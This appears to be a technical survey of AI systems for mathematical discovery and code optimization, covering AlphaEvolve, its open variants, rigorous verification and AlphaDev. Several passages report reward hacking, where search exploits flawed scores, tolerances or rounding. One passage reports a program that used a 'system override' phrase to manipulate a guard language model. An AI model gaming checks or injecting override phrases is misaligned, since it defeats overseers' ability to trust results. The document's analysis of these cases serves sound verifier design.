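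AlphaEvolve's results depend on how candidate solutions are scored. One task was to arrange cylinders so that every two of them touch. A score that counts touching pairs is the same for a near miss as for a wide gap. AlphaEvolve did better with a score based on the distances between the cylinders, which rises as a gap closes. Its results also improved when an expert on the problem wrote the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve works well when the answer is a new combination of standard ideas, and is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new idea.

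### Kakeya sets: from a program to a Lean proof

The most complete success was on *Kakeya sets*, which contain a full line in every direction. The points form a grid with whole-number coordinates modulo a prime p, so a line that leaves one side of the grid re-enters on the other. In the 3×3 grid, lines run in four directions, and the smallest Kakeya sets have seven points. One such set contains every point except (1, 2) and (2, 1). It includes a row, a column, the diagonal (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and the wrapped line (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 2).

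In d dimensions, the smallest Kakeya sets have about p^d / 2^(d−1) points when p is large. Mathematicians already knew constructions of that size, so only the smaller terms were left to improve. Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode and scored each program on many large primes. In three dimensions, one of AlphaEvolve's constructions has

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. It uses the remainders that square numbers leave modulo p, which for p = 5 are 0, 1 and 4. There are (p + 1)/2 of them. The main part of the set has one point for each value of the first coordinate and each ordered pair of these remainders, or 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 points for p = 5. Eight more points complete the set, for a total of 53 out of 125. The best earlier construction had the same p³ and p² terms, so the gain is at most proportional to p.

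The evaluator had tested only some primes, so the general claim needed a proof. The team gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system for long chains of reasoning, which derived the formula and wrote an informal proof. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, then turned the informal proof into one that Lean could check. This was possible because the argument, though long, was elementary and used only material already in mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

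In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16

points, plus an error term that grows no faster than p^1.5. Deep Think's proof connected the size to elliptic curves, equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. The number of solutions to such an equation modulo p varies irregularly from prime to prime, so there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The proof was also too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians had to check it themselves. They did the same in five dimensions. AlphaEvolve could still find constructions in these cases, but the automatic checking of the proof had stopped working.

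The four-dimensional set is also close to a published one. After a change of coordinates, the two differ only inside a three-dimensional slice. The team had not given AlphaEvolve the paper with the published set, though it may have been in the language model's training data.

### Nikodym sets and the effect of a hint

In a *Nikodym set*, every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's first three-dimensional construction used complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyze. The mathematicians improved on AlphaEvolve's result by using simpler surfaces and adding a random choice. For large p, their set leaves out about 2.44·p²·ln p of the p³ points, more than any earlier construction. Tao gave the proof in a separate paper.

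AlphaEvolve found smaller two-dimensional Nikodym sets after it was given a hint. When the number of coordinate values q is the square of a prime, mathematicians know of Nikodym sets that leave out about q^1.5 of the q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out a multiple of q·ln q points. For q = 961, q^1.5 is 29,791 and q·ln q is about 6,600. The team then repeated the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that sets leaving out about q^1.5 points were possible, but not how to construct them. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^1.5 points, and it eventually matched the known size with several constructions.

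A single comparison cannot show how reliably such hints work. On an open problem, nobody knows which target is reachable, so results on solved problems may overstate what the system can do alone. Gómez-Serrano also told Quanta Magazine that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to help, though the team does not know why.

### Gadgets that prove problems hard

Finding the exact best answer to many optimization problems is *NP-hard*, which means that a polynomial-time method would prove P equals NP. Researchers also study how close a fast algorithm can get. The MAX-4-CUT problem is to divide the points of a graph into four groups so that as many lines as possible join different groups. Researchers had proved that guaranteeing more than 98.83% of the maximum is NP-hard. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) lowered that figure to 98.7% in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*.

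Such proofs often use *gadgets*, small structures that translate one problem into another. (They are unrelated to the gadgets in quantum circuits.) A classic example starts with the condition that at least one of x1, x2 and x3 is true. It adds a helper variable z and replaces the condition with ten simpler ones:

- x1, x2, x3 and z are each true (four conditions).
- x1 and x2 are not both true, and the same holds for the other two pairs (three conditions).
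- x1 is true or z is false, and the same holds for x2 and x3 (three conditions).

Some choice of z satisfies seven of the ten if at least one of the x's is true, but no choice satisfies more than six if all three are false. (The paper prints the last group with x1, x2 and x3 negated, which would allow seven even when all three are false.) Researchers replace every condition in a large problem with a copy of the gadget, so the difference between seven and six carries over to problems of any size. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, call this step *lifting*. Lifting lets a check of one finite object support a theorem about infinitely many cases.

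The MAX-4-CUT gadget has 19 variables with four possible values each, so a direct check has to go through about 4^19, or 275 billion, combinations. Nagda and colleagues therefore had AlphaEvolve evolve the verifier too, with speed as the score. The new verifier was 10,000 times faster and took about a second per gadget, where the old one would have taken nearly three hours.

A search for a faster verifier can easily produce an incorrect one, so the researchers tested each version on 20 kinds of randomly generated problems and had a language model review the code. Either safeguard alone let incorrect verifiers through, but the two together were enough, as far as the researchers could tell by inspecting the code. For problems too large to check directly, they had to rely on answers from earlier evolved verifiers. An undetected bug could have wasted the search but not produced a false theorem,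 because the researchers rechecked the final gadgets with the original slow method.

AlphaEvolve also found gadgets for MAX-3-CUT, which proved that guaranteeing more than 96.49% of the maximum is NP-hard. This beat earlier gadgets, but a different kind of proof holds the stronger record of 94.1%. For the traveling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest round trip when distances obey the triangle inequality. A new AlphaEvolve gadget with 12 points proved that guaranteeing a tour less than 1/110 (0.91%) longer than the shortest is NP-hard, improving on the previous figure of 1/116 (0.86%). The best known algorithm guarantees only a tour about 50% longer than the shortest.

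For a third result, the researchers needed *Ramanujan graphs*, which resemble random graphs in a precise sense, with unusually large cuts. A cut divides a graph's points into two groups, and its size is the number of lines between them. Finding the largest cut can take exponential time, so AlphaEvolve proposed a cut with each graph and the evaluator only had to count the lines crossing it. Earlier graphs had at most 12 points, while AlphaEvolve found useful ones with up to 163, including those for a variant of the task. If a published conjecture holds, one of these graphs implies that no efficient method can certify that typical random graphs with four lines per point have no cut above 91.1% of their lines. The researchers proved by hand that certifying a limit of 91.6% is possible.

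### Ramsey numbers

The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every graph with n points contains either r points that are all joined to each other or s points with no lines between them. A ring of five points has neither three points that are all joined nor three with no lines between them, so R(3, 3) is at least 6. In general, a graph with n points that contains neither kind of group proves that R(r, s) is at least n + 1.

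In a second paper titled *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve nine lower bounds on Ramsey numbers. Five rose by one, and the largest increase was for R(4, 19), from 213 to 219. Each evolved program returned a valid graph and a larger, possibly invalid one. The score was the size of the valid graph, doubled if it tied the record and quadrupled if it beat it. The larger graph added up to half a point if it had few forbidden groups, which rewarded programs that came close to a larger valid graph.

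AlphaEvolve also matched every Ramsey number whose exact value is known, though for R(3, 3) and R(3, 4) the language model simply recalled the graphs. The evolved search programs that succeeded for one pair (r, s) generally did not work for others.

Two of the tools that have since improved Ramsey bounds were much simpler than AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve had raised the bound for R(4, 20) from 234 to 237. In August 2026, Yu (2026), in *Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252*, raised it to 252. Yu placed 251 points on a circle and joined two of them if their distance was in a chosen set of 32. There are roughly 10^30 ways to choose 32 of the 125 possible distances. Yu used number theory to select pools of 50 distances and searched within those pools, each of which allows about 2 × 10^13 choices. Because every point in such a graph looks the same, the program had to check the surroundings of only one, and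 the slow part of the check took about 1.4 seconds. AlphaEvolve's program for R(4, 20) also started from circular graphs, so the gain probably came from the choice of pools.

*Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (Cremer, October 2026) raised the lower bounds for R(6, 8) from 134 to 135 and for R(8, 10) from 343 to 345. An ordinary coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote and ran the search programs under Cremer's guidance. The programs added a point to a published graph and then removed the forbidden groups of points this created. The first improvement took less than two hours. Three ChatGPT sessions with GPT-6 Pro also reached a bound of 344 for R(8, 10) from a one-sentence request.

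Nagda and colleagues wrote in their Ramsey paper that it was unclear whether direct prompting could find such objects. Cremer's results show that it can, at least for one Ramsey number. But Cremer does not report how many sessions failed, so the results do not show whether an evolving population of programs still helps.

### Open versions of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is not open source, and several groups have written their own versions. OpenEvolve is the most direct copy. It sorts programs into a grid by features such as code length and keeps the best one in each cell, so a good short program can survive alongside a better long one.

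ShinkaEvolve, a system from Sakana AI, makes three changes intended to reduce the number of model calls (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025). It prefers parents that score well but have few offspring. It rejects near-duplicates of existing programs before running them. It also chooses among several language models, favoring those whose recent edits have improved scores most.

ShinkaEvolve was tested on packing 26 circles into a unit square, where the score is the sum of the radii. AlphaEvolve had reached 2.635862 in May 2025. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.635982 with only 150 programs, an improvement of less than 0.005%. AlphaEvolve's later result was 2.635983, which two other systems also reached, so this problem can now distinguish systems by efficiency but hardly by score.

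*CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) evolves the prompts as well as the programs. A prompt's score is the best score of any program it has produced. CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. With equal budgets and the same models, it beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine. On two circle-packing problems, it beat AlphaEvolve's published scores with a freely downloadable model, at about a tenth of the cost of a set of commercial ones. It did much worse than AlphaEvolve on two autocorrelation problems, which ask how evenly a function can overlap with its own mirror image as one slides past the other.

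Most of the programs in such runs do not lead to the winning program. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and two other systems, each with 100 rounds. On mathematical problems, the typical winning program was only six edits away from the starting one. Changing numerical settings was the most common kind of edit, and about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

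### Training the model during the search

AlphaEvolve's language model does not change during a run, so it can learn from earlier attempts only through its prompt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which also trains the model on its own attempts at the problem. The model writes a batch of 512 programs, the evaluator scores them, and the system adjusts the model before the next batch. A run of 50 batches, or 25,600 programs, costs about $500.

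Ordinary training raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore maximizes

log E[exp(β·R)],

where R is the score, E is the average over attempts and β controls how much the best attempts count. Suppose one approach always scores 1, and another scores 2 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The first has the better average, 1 against 0.2. With β = 5, however, the formula gives 5.0 for the first and 7.7 for the second, so training favors the riskier one.

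One of its test problems, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, involves splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size, A and B, so that the most common difference a − b, with a in A and b in B, occurs as few times as possible. For n = 2, the split {1, 4} and {2, 3} gives the differences −2, −1, 1 and 2 once each, so the minimum count is 1. As n grows, the minimum count divided by n approaches a constant, and the task is to prove upper bounds on that constant. The table also includes the two autocorrelation problems. The last four rows use the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

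| Method | Erdős problem (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 0.380924 | 1.50530 | 0.8962 |
| AlphaEvolve, November 2025 | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| 25,600 independent attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
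| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| Written memory | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |

TTT-Discover's improvement on AlphaEvolve's Erdős bound was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's improvement on the human bound. But independent attempts, with no evolution or training, also beat AlphaEvolve on this problem, so part of the gain may come from the newer model or the number of attempts. On the autocorrelation problems, independent attempts did much worse than TTT-Discover. The reported figures probably understate OpenEvolve's performance, because its long prompts left too little room for many answers to finish.

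The last row comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* They kept TTT-Discover's search but replaced the training with two sets of notes that the model writes for its own use. One set records practical lessons from failed programs, and the other records ideas that raised a score and might work elsewhere. This took 83% to 85% less computation than training and gave slightly better scores on all five problems they tried. The scores for training come from the original papers, and the differences are small enough that luck may explain some of them. The saving in computation is much larger, and it suggests that a model can reuse what worked with far less computation than retraining takes.

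### Bijections, where the score was the problem

A *bijection* pairs the members of two collections so that each has exactly one partner. Mathematicians want a pairing rule that explains why the collections are the same size. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (Brown, He and colleagues, 2025) describes using OpenEvolve to look for such rules. All three problems involved *Dyck paths*, which are routes through a square grid that go only north or east and never cross below the diagonal.

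OpenEvolve found a known bijection for the first problem after 60 rounds. The second problem was to find a bijection between Dyck paths and permutations in which no three entries appear in decreasing order. There are 14 of each for size 4, and OpenEvolve's best program reached only 13 of the permutations, so it was not a bijection. GPT-5 had found a known bijection for this problem when asked directly, but during the search the models kept returning to a famous method for a closely related problem. The third problem was open, and OpenEvolve did not solve it.

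The score averaged how many members of the second collection the program reached, how rarely it gave two inputs the same output, and how many outputs were valid. A program that reaches 13 of 14 permutations may still use an entirely wrong idea, so a high score does not mean that the search is close to a solution. In the first problem, 73 programs computed 26 different pairings but had only ten different values for the first part of the score.

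Programs could also score perfectly without explaining anything. Some listed both collections and paired their items in order, which gives a correct bijection. Brown and colleagues prohibited this and had a language model check for it. On the open problem, OpenEvolve then produced a program that searched through paths until it found one with the required property. This program scored almost perfectly but also gave no explanation.

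The language model used to judge the programs could not replace a good score, because its repeated ratings of the same program ranged from worst to best. Brown and colleagues suggest using such a model only to filter out obvious cheating and having a mathematician inspect the top programs during the run. Running 200 rounds cost about $10, so computing was not the main obstacle.

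## Rounding errors and rigorous checks of numerical constructions

Circle packings and autocorrelation bounds involve real numbers, which computers usually round to floating-point numbers with about 16 decimal digits. The number 0.1 has no finite binary form, just as 1/3 has no finite decimal form, so the computer stores the nearest floating-point number. Adding the stored versions of 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, slightly more than the stored version of 0.3. Two circles with radii of 0.1 and 0.2 and centers 0.3 apart touch without overlapping, but a program that tests whether the radii add up to at most 0.3 rejects them.

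### Three ways to get a wrong score

Verifiers usually handle rounding errors by allowing overlaps up to a small limit, called a tolerance, but a search can exploit it. For example, the task might be to place two circles in a unit square without overlap, with the sum of their radii as the score. If the radii add up to s, the centers differ by at most 1 − s horizontally and vertically, so they are at most √2·(1 − s) apart. The circles avoid overlapping only if that distance is at least s, so s can't exceed 2 − √2, or about 0.5857864. Two circles of radius 0.292894 in opposite corners have radii that add up to 0.585788 and centers 0.585784 apart, so they overlap by about 0.000004. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.00001 accepts them and reports a score above the proven maximum.

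The same overlap tolerance can raise the score more when there are more circles. If 26 circles may each overlap their neighbors and the walls by 0.000001, every radius can grow by half that amount, which adds 0.000013 to the score, the sum of the radii. ShinkaEvolve's score of 2.635982 and AlphaEvolve's 2.635983 differ by less than a tenth of that increase.

A score can also be wrong because the verifier tests a condition only at the points of a grid. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

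f(x) = (x − 0.4)(x − 0.5)

passes, because at every grid point one factor is zero or both have the same sign. But f(0.45) is −0.0025. A grid ten times finer would catch this function but not (x − 0.44)(x − 0.45), and the search can multiply that by a million to make the dip as deep as it needs.

A *Lipschitz bound*, which limits how fast a function can change, closes this loophole. The slope of f is never steeper than 1.1 between 0 and 1, and no point there is more than 0.05 from the grid, so f can fall at most 0.055 below its value at the nearest grid point. If the verifier requires a value of at least 0.055 at every grid point, any function with this slope limit that passes is nonnegative between 0 and 1. The verifier then rejects f, which is zero at 0.4 and 0.5, and accepts f + 0.055.

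The third problem is cancellation, which occurs when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The true value of (1 − cos x)/x² is always below 0.5. At x = 1.1 × 10^-8, cos x is about 1 − 6.05 × 10^-17, but the nearest floating-point number is 1 − 1.11 × 10^-16. Subtracting this rounded value from 1 removes all the correct digits, so rounding error makes up a large part of the result. The program then computes 0.92, and a search for large values would keep this incorrect value.

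### Cheating in the 67-problem study

Georgiev and colleagues use the term "cheating phenomenon" for cases where AlphaEvolve exploits a flaw in the setup instead of solving the problem. This happened with the first problem they tried, which concerned the overlap between a function and shifted copies of itself. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and it always ended up with a very irregular one that received an impossibly high score from their numerical integration. They did not fix the scoring method, but say that if they tried again, they would allow only step functions with bounded heights and fixed step widths, which a program can integrate exactly.

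The researchers did repair the score for a problem about triangles in graphs. The problem is to find the smallest possible share of vertex triples that form triangles, given the share of all possible edges that a graph contains. Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, which is a curve. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each of which gives a point on or above this curve. The first score joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, where smaller was better. AlphaEvolve soon achieved a smaller area than the one under Razborov's curve.

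The curve showing the minimum proportion of triangles for each proportion of edges bulges upward in places, so a straight line drawn across a bulge underestimates the minimum. A large graph with half of all possible edges can have no triangles, while in one with two-thirds of them, at least 22.2% of vertex triples must form triangles. Halfway between these two edge proportions, the straight line gives 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%.

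The repair uses a Lipschitz bound. As the share of lines grows, the minimum share of triangles never falls, and it rises at most three times as fast. At the halfway point, the graph on the left therefore limits the minimum to 25%, and the graph on the right limits it to 22.2%. The new score uses the lower limit, which can overestimate the minimum but never underestimate it. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

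The table shows safeguards in four other problems.

| Problem | Exploit | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Make seven infinite cylinders all touch each other | Nearly parallel cylinders, for which the distance calculation is inaccurate | All contacts must lie in a cube with sides of 100 |
| Find a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance | Corners almost on top of each other | The score divides the error by the square of the shortest side |
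| Place points so that no large group forms a convex polygon | Points that nearly coincide or nearly lie on a line | The verifier rejects them |
| Identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model | Questions that got the model to reveal the function | The model can answer only yes or no |

The last safeguard left another weakness, because the cheap model often answered incorrectly. In a similar experiment, AlphaEvolve had to find a $110 prize by questioning three guards, played by cheap language models. It quickly found a logically perfect strategy, but the guards misunderstood the questions, so it won only $83 on average. AlphaEvolve's final program told a guard that a "system override" required it to tell the truth, and won $110 every time.

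### Autocorrelation: finitely many points are enough

For some problems, a finite check covers every point. The first autocorrelation problem concerns functions f that are never negative and are zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. The *autoconvolution* of f is

g(t) = ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx.

The problem is to find the largest constant C for which the maximum of g is always at least C times the square of the integral of f. Any one choice of f gives an upper bound on C.

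Suppose f is a step function with n steps of equal width and heights v_0 to v_(n−1). Multiplying and integrating two steps gives a triangular bump, so g consists of straight pieces that join at evenly spaced points. A straight piece is highest at one of its ends, so the verifier only has to check the joints. The bound is

2n × max_j (Σ_k v_k·v_(j−k)) / (Σ_k v_k)².

With two steps of heights 2 and 1, the sums at the joints are 4, 4 and 1, and the heights add up to 3. This proves that C is at most 4 × 4/9, or about 1.778. If the heights are whole numbers, the bound is an exact fraction.

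Searches have lowered the bound by using many more steps. Some of the recent improvements come from EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems, discuss them and build on each other's work. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the site and its results.

| Source | Upper bound on C |
|---|---|
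| The function 1/√(2x + 1/2), once thought to be the best possible | 1.57080 |
| Best bound before AlphaEvolve, according to Georgiev and colleagues | 1.50992 |
| Best human result in the TTT-Discover comparison | 1.50973 |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 1.5053 |
| AlphaEvolve, November 2025 | 1.5032 |
| TTT-Discover, 2026 | 1.5028629 |
| EinsteinArena, 2026 | 1.5028609 |
| Written memory (Liu and colleagues), 2026 | 1.50275 |

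The best lower bound that Georgiev and colleagues give is 1.28, so C could still be much smaller. Rounding is harmless here, even though EinsteinArena improved on TTT-Discover by only 0.000002. The heights are never negative, so no terms cancel, and adding 50,000 products directly causes a relative error of about 10^-11 at most.

The second autocorrelation problem asks for the largest possible value of ∫g² divided by the product of ∫g and the maximum of g. Checking only the joints does not work here, because the square of a straight piece is curved and the verifier has to integrate it. For a single step, the true ratio is 2/3, but replacing the integrals with sums over the joints gives a perfect score of 1. Bianchi and colleagues' printed formula seems to use such sums. The agents' best score was 0.9626, so the program that scored them probably integrates correctly.

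### Kissing numbers in whole numbers

The *kissing number* is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. Two outer balls do not overlap if the directions to their centers are at least 60 degrees apart. In good arrangements, many of these angles are exactly 60 degrees, so even a tiny rounding error can make a valid arrangement look invalid or an invalid one look valid.

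In 11 dimensions, the best arrangement before AlphaEvolve had 592 balls. AlphaEvolve found one with 593 by reducing the total overlap between the balls. Georgiev and colleagues report that a total overlap below about 10^-20 was small enough for them to prove that a valid arrangement exists.

A computer can check the arrangement of 593 balls in whole numbers by using one point with whole-number coordinates in the direction of each ball. The arrangement is valid if the shortest distance between any two points is at least as long as the longest distance from a point to the origin. In the triangle formed by the origin and any two of the points, the side between the points is then at least as long as each of the other sides. The angle at the origin is opposite that side, so it is at least as large as each of the other angles and therefore at least 60 degrees.

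In three dimensions, for example, there are 12 points with one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1. Each point's squared distance from the origin is 2, and the squared distance between any two is at least 2, so 12 balls fit. For 593 points, the computer must check 175,528 pairs. All the squared distances are whole numbers, so it does not have to round anything.

EinsteinArena's agents then looked for an arrangement of 594 balls. One agent's submission reduced the total overlap from about 0.156 to 0.0119, and others refined it until ordinary floating-point numbers could no longer measure the overlap. Bianchi and colleagues had to upgrade the verifier to 80 decimal digits. An agent called KawaiiCorgi reduced the overlap to about 10^-50, but even an overlap that small does not by itself prove that a valid arrangement exists. The agent then found that most of the *inner products*,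 the sums of the products of matching coordinates, were close to whole numbers. Setting these to exact whole numbers produced a valid arrangement.

The same method led to 600 balls, and a different construction reached 604. The second construction places all the centers at distance 2 from the origin, so the inner product of any two centers must be at most 2. Of the centers, 496 have whole-number coordinates, and the other 108 involve √2. The largest irrational inner product is 1 + 2√2/3, which is less than 2 because 8 < 9 and therefore 2√2 < 3.

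*New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) and *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) both still gave 604 as the record in September. Georgiev and colleagues list 868 as the best upper bound.

A very small overlap does not guarantee that a valid arrangement is nearby. In 12 dimensions, where the record is 841, *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) reports an arrangement of 842 balls whose smallest angle is about 59.94 degrees. Attempts to make it valid had failed. Shrinking the outer balls would remove the overlap, but they must be the same size as the central one.

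### Certifying a packing

A nearly valid circle packing is easy to repair by shrinking the circles. *Interval arithmetic* can show whether a repair is necessary. It replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound, and rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value stays between them.

In the faulty two-circle packing, the centers differ by 0.414212 in each direction. The distance between them is √2 times that, and √2 lies between 1.414213 and 1.414214. To six decimals, the distance is therefore between 0.585783 and 0.585785. The radii add up to 0.585788, which is more than the upper bound, so the circles overlap. If the sum had fallen between the two bounds, the program would have needed more digits to decide. If two circles touch exactly, the program may be unable to decide no matter how many digits it uses.

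Reducing each radius by 0.0000025 while leaving the centers in place repairs the packing. The radii then add up to 0.585783, which is no more than the lower bound on the distance, so the packing is valid. Its score is 0.000005 lower than the false score and 0.0000034 below the true maximum.

Rounding to fractions loses even less. The best radius when the two circles are equal is 0.29289321…, which rounds down to 0.292893. If each center is exactly that far from the two nearest walls, the centers differ by 0.414214 in each direction. The verifier can avoid the square root by comparing squares, in millionths:

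585,786² = 343,145,237,796

2 × 414,214² = 343,146,475,592

The first number is smaller, so the circles don't overlap. Their score of 0.585786 is only 0.0000004 below the maximum.

If the largest overlap among 26 circles is 10^-12, subtracting that amount from every radius lowers the score by only 2.6 × 10^-11. Anyone who claims a packing record can therefore remove the tolerance and keep almost the same score.

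Exact checks are slower than floating-point ones. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues used both a fast floating-point verifier and a slower one that calculated with fractions. Running the slower check only on the best construction found, like running a finer simulator only on the final design, may be too late to keep the search from favoring constructions that score well only because of rounding errors.

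A rigorous check also gave a smaller volume in a puzzle about moving a sofa through a three-dimensional corridor with two turns. Georgiev and colleagues estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's sofa at 1.84. When they counted only small cells that stayed entirely inside the corridor throughout the journey, they got a guaranteed volume of 1.81, which is still more than the 1.77 they estimate for the better of two earlier designs.

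A limit on slope can also certify a score after the search. On EinsteinArena, agents looked for a polynomial of degree 69, with every coefficient 1 or −1, whose largest size on the unit circle is as small as possible. The verifier tests a million points, so it may miss the true maximum. But a theorem of Sergei Bernstein limits the slope on the circle to 69 times the maximum, so the true maximum is at most 0.022% higher than the tested one. The agents' tested score was 1.28093, so their true score is at most 1.2813, still well below the previous best of 1.34093.

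Shrinking does not help when a problem requires exact equality, as with the touching cylinders. AlphaEvolve found seven cylinders with a total squared error of about 10^-23, but a small error does not prove that an exact solution exists. Interval arithmetic can supply that proof. For example, x² − 2 is negative at 1.414 and positive at 1.415, so it is zero somewhere in between, and similar methods work for many equations at once. Georgiev and colleagues suggest using the interval library Arb this way for their new *spherical designs*, sets of points on a sphere over which certain polynomials have the same average as over the whole sphere. They accepted any set with an error below 10^-8 and left the proofs for later.

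### Disputed packing records

The first argument over AlphaEvolve's circle packings was about the last few digits. Existing record tables listed scores to three decimals, so the AlphaEvolve team published shortened coordinates that were just good enough to improve the third decimal. Others soon refined the coordinates, and a discussion on OpenEvolve's code page reported a score of 2.635977 for 26 circles, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635862.

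Timo Berthold also published improvements in a post on the analytics company FICO's blog about global optimization software, which looks for the best solution to a general set of equations and inequalities. Berthold also beat AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 14 points in three dimensions, where the goal is to minimize the ratio of the largest distance between points to the smallest.

Georgiev and colleagues replied with a short new run that beat the refined circle packings, and argued that further gains would depend mainly on how much computing people were willing to use. Existing tools did not always improve on AlphaEvolve's results. Damek Davis tried several optimization methods on its autocorrelation bound and could not improve it, although later AI systems did.

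Some newer packing records beat the old ones by so little that a tiny tolerance for overlap could reverse the ranking. For 21 circles in a rectangle, EinsteinArena's agents raised the score from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. Letting the circles overlap by about 0.000000015 would produce the same gain. The site's published rules allow no overlap. A new leader must also beat the old score by a set minimum, which Bianchi and colleagues chose partly so that rounding differences between evaluators could not change the ranking.

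## Faster code and system policies scored by timers and simulators, 2023 to 2026

Unlike a packing's score, which depends only on the packing, a program's running time also depends on the processor, the compiler, the input and the method of measurement. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, timed two routines that each sort three numbers. With one compiler, the test took 354,085 nanoseconds for the slower routine and 299,526 for the faster one, a ratio of 1.18. Each total included 74,052 nanoseconds spent reading the test data, and without that time the ratio is 1.24. With another compiler, it is only 1.06.

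Graphics chips (GPUs) are harder to time because the main processor hands a job to the GPU and moves on to its next instruction without waiting for the result. If the timer stops at that point, it measures only how long the handover took.

Testing every candidate policy for a data center or a database on live machines would be slow and risky, so researchers usually replay a *trace*, a recording of past requests, through a simulator of the system. The recorded requests arrive in the same order whatever the policy does, whereas in a live system a slow answer can delay the user's next request. A trace also covers only the period of the recording.

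### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Sorting functions typically split a long list into short pieces and sort those with small routines. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepMind's AlphaDev, which looks for better machine-code versions of these routines. Like AlphaTensor, it plays a one-player game with a neural network and a tree search. Each move adds one instruction to the program. The network receives the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after running it on test inputs. The reward depends on how much of the output is correct and on either the program's length or its running time.

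Correctness is easy to check for a program that only compares and copies three numbers. Three numbers can be in only 13 different orders, counting ties, and the program treats all inputs in the same order alike, so testing one input in each order proves that it works.

AlphaDev reduced the routine for sorting exactly three numbers from 18 instructions to 17 and the one for five numbers from 46 to 42. For four numbers, it only matched the human version, at 28. One of its savings applies after a routine has put B and C in order. The standard method then calculates the smallest number as min(A, B, C). Since B is no larger than C, min(A, B) gives the same answer with one fewer instruction.

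A program with fewer instructions is not always faster, especially if it contains jumps. For routines that accept lists of different lengths, AlphaDev therefore ran separate searches for short programs and for fast ones. The last row of the table describes a routine that decodes whole numbers in Google's format for storing data.

| Routine | Instructions, human version | Instructions, AlphaDev's shortest | Time saved by AlphaDev's fastest |
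|---|---|---|---|
| Sort up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 | 3.9% |
| Sort up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 | 5.3% |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 | 5.8% |
| Decode a whole number | 31 | 27 | 67% |

Mankowitz and colleagues timed each program 1,000 times, on 10,000 random inputs each time, and used the fifth percentile of the results. They assumed that most disturbances, such as another program interrupting the test, only add time, so the fast runs are closest to the program's true running time. They spread the measurements over ten machines during training and over 100 for the final comparison.

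Timing programs is slow, so AlphaDev's network learned to predict running times, and the system measured fewer than one program in 50,000. Mankowitz and colleagues also adapted STOKE's random search to the same task. Timing the program after every change would have been too slow, so this search used program length as its score. Starting from nothing, it tried up to 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev tried at most 12 million, and it still missed the best ones. When it started from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev on the routines for exactly three, four and five numbers, with less computation.

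LLVM's standard C++ library adopted the new routines. In benchmarks, sorting five numbers became up to 70% faster, but sorting more than 250,000 became only about 1.7% faster, because the small routines handle only part of the sorting in a long list. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that the speedup from building the routines into quicksort, a common sorting method, also depends on the order of the input. On random lists, the best speedup was about 1.25 times at 10,000 numbers, and it shrank as the lists grew. On lists that were already in order, one version stayed about 1.5 times faster up to a million numbers.

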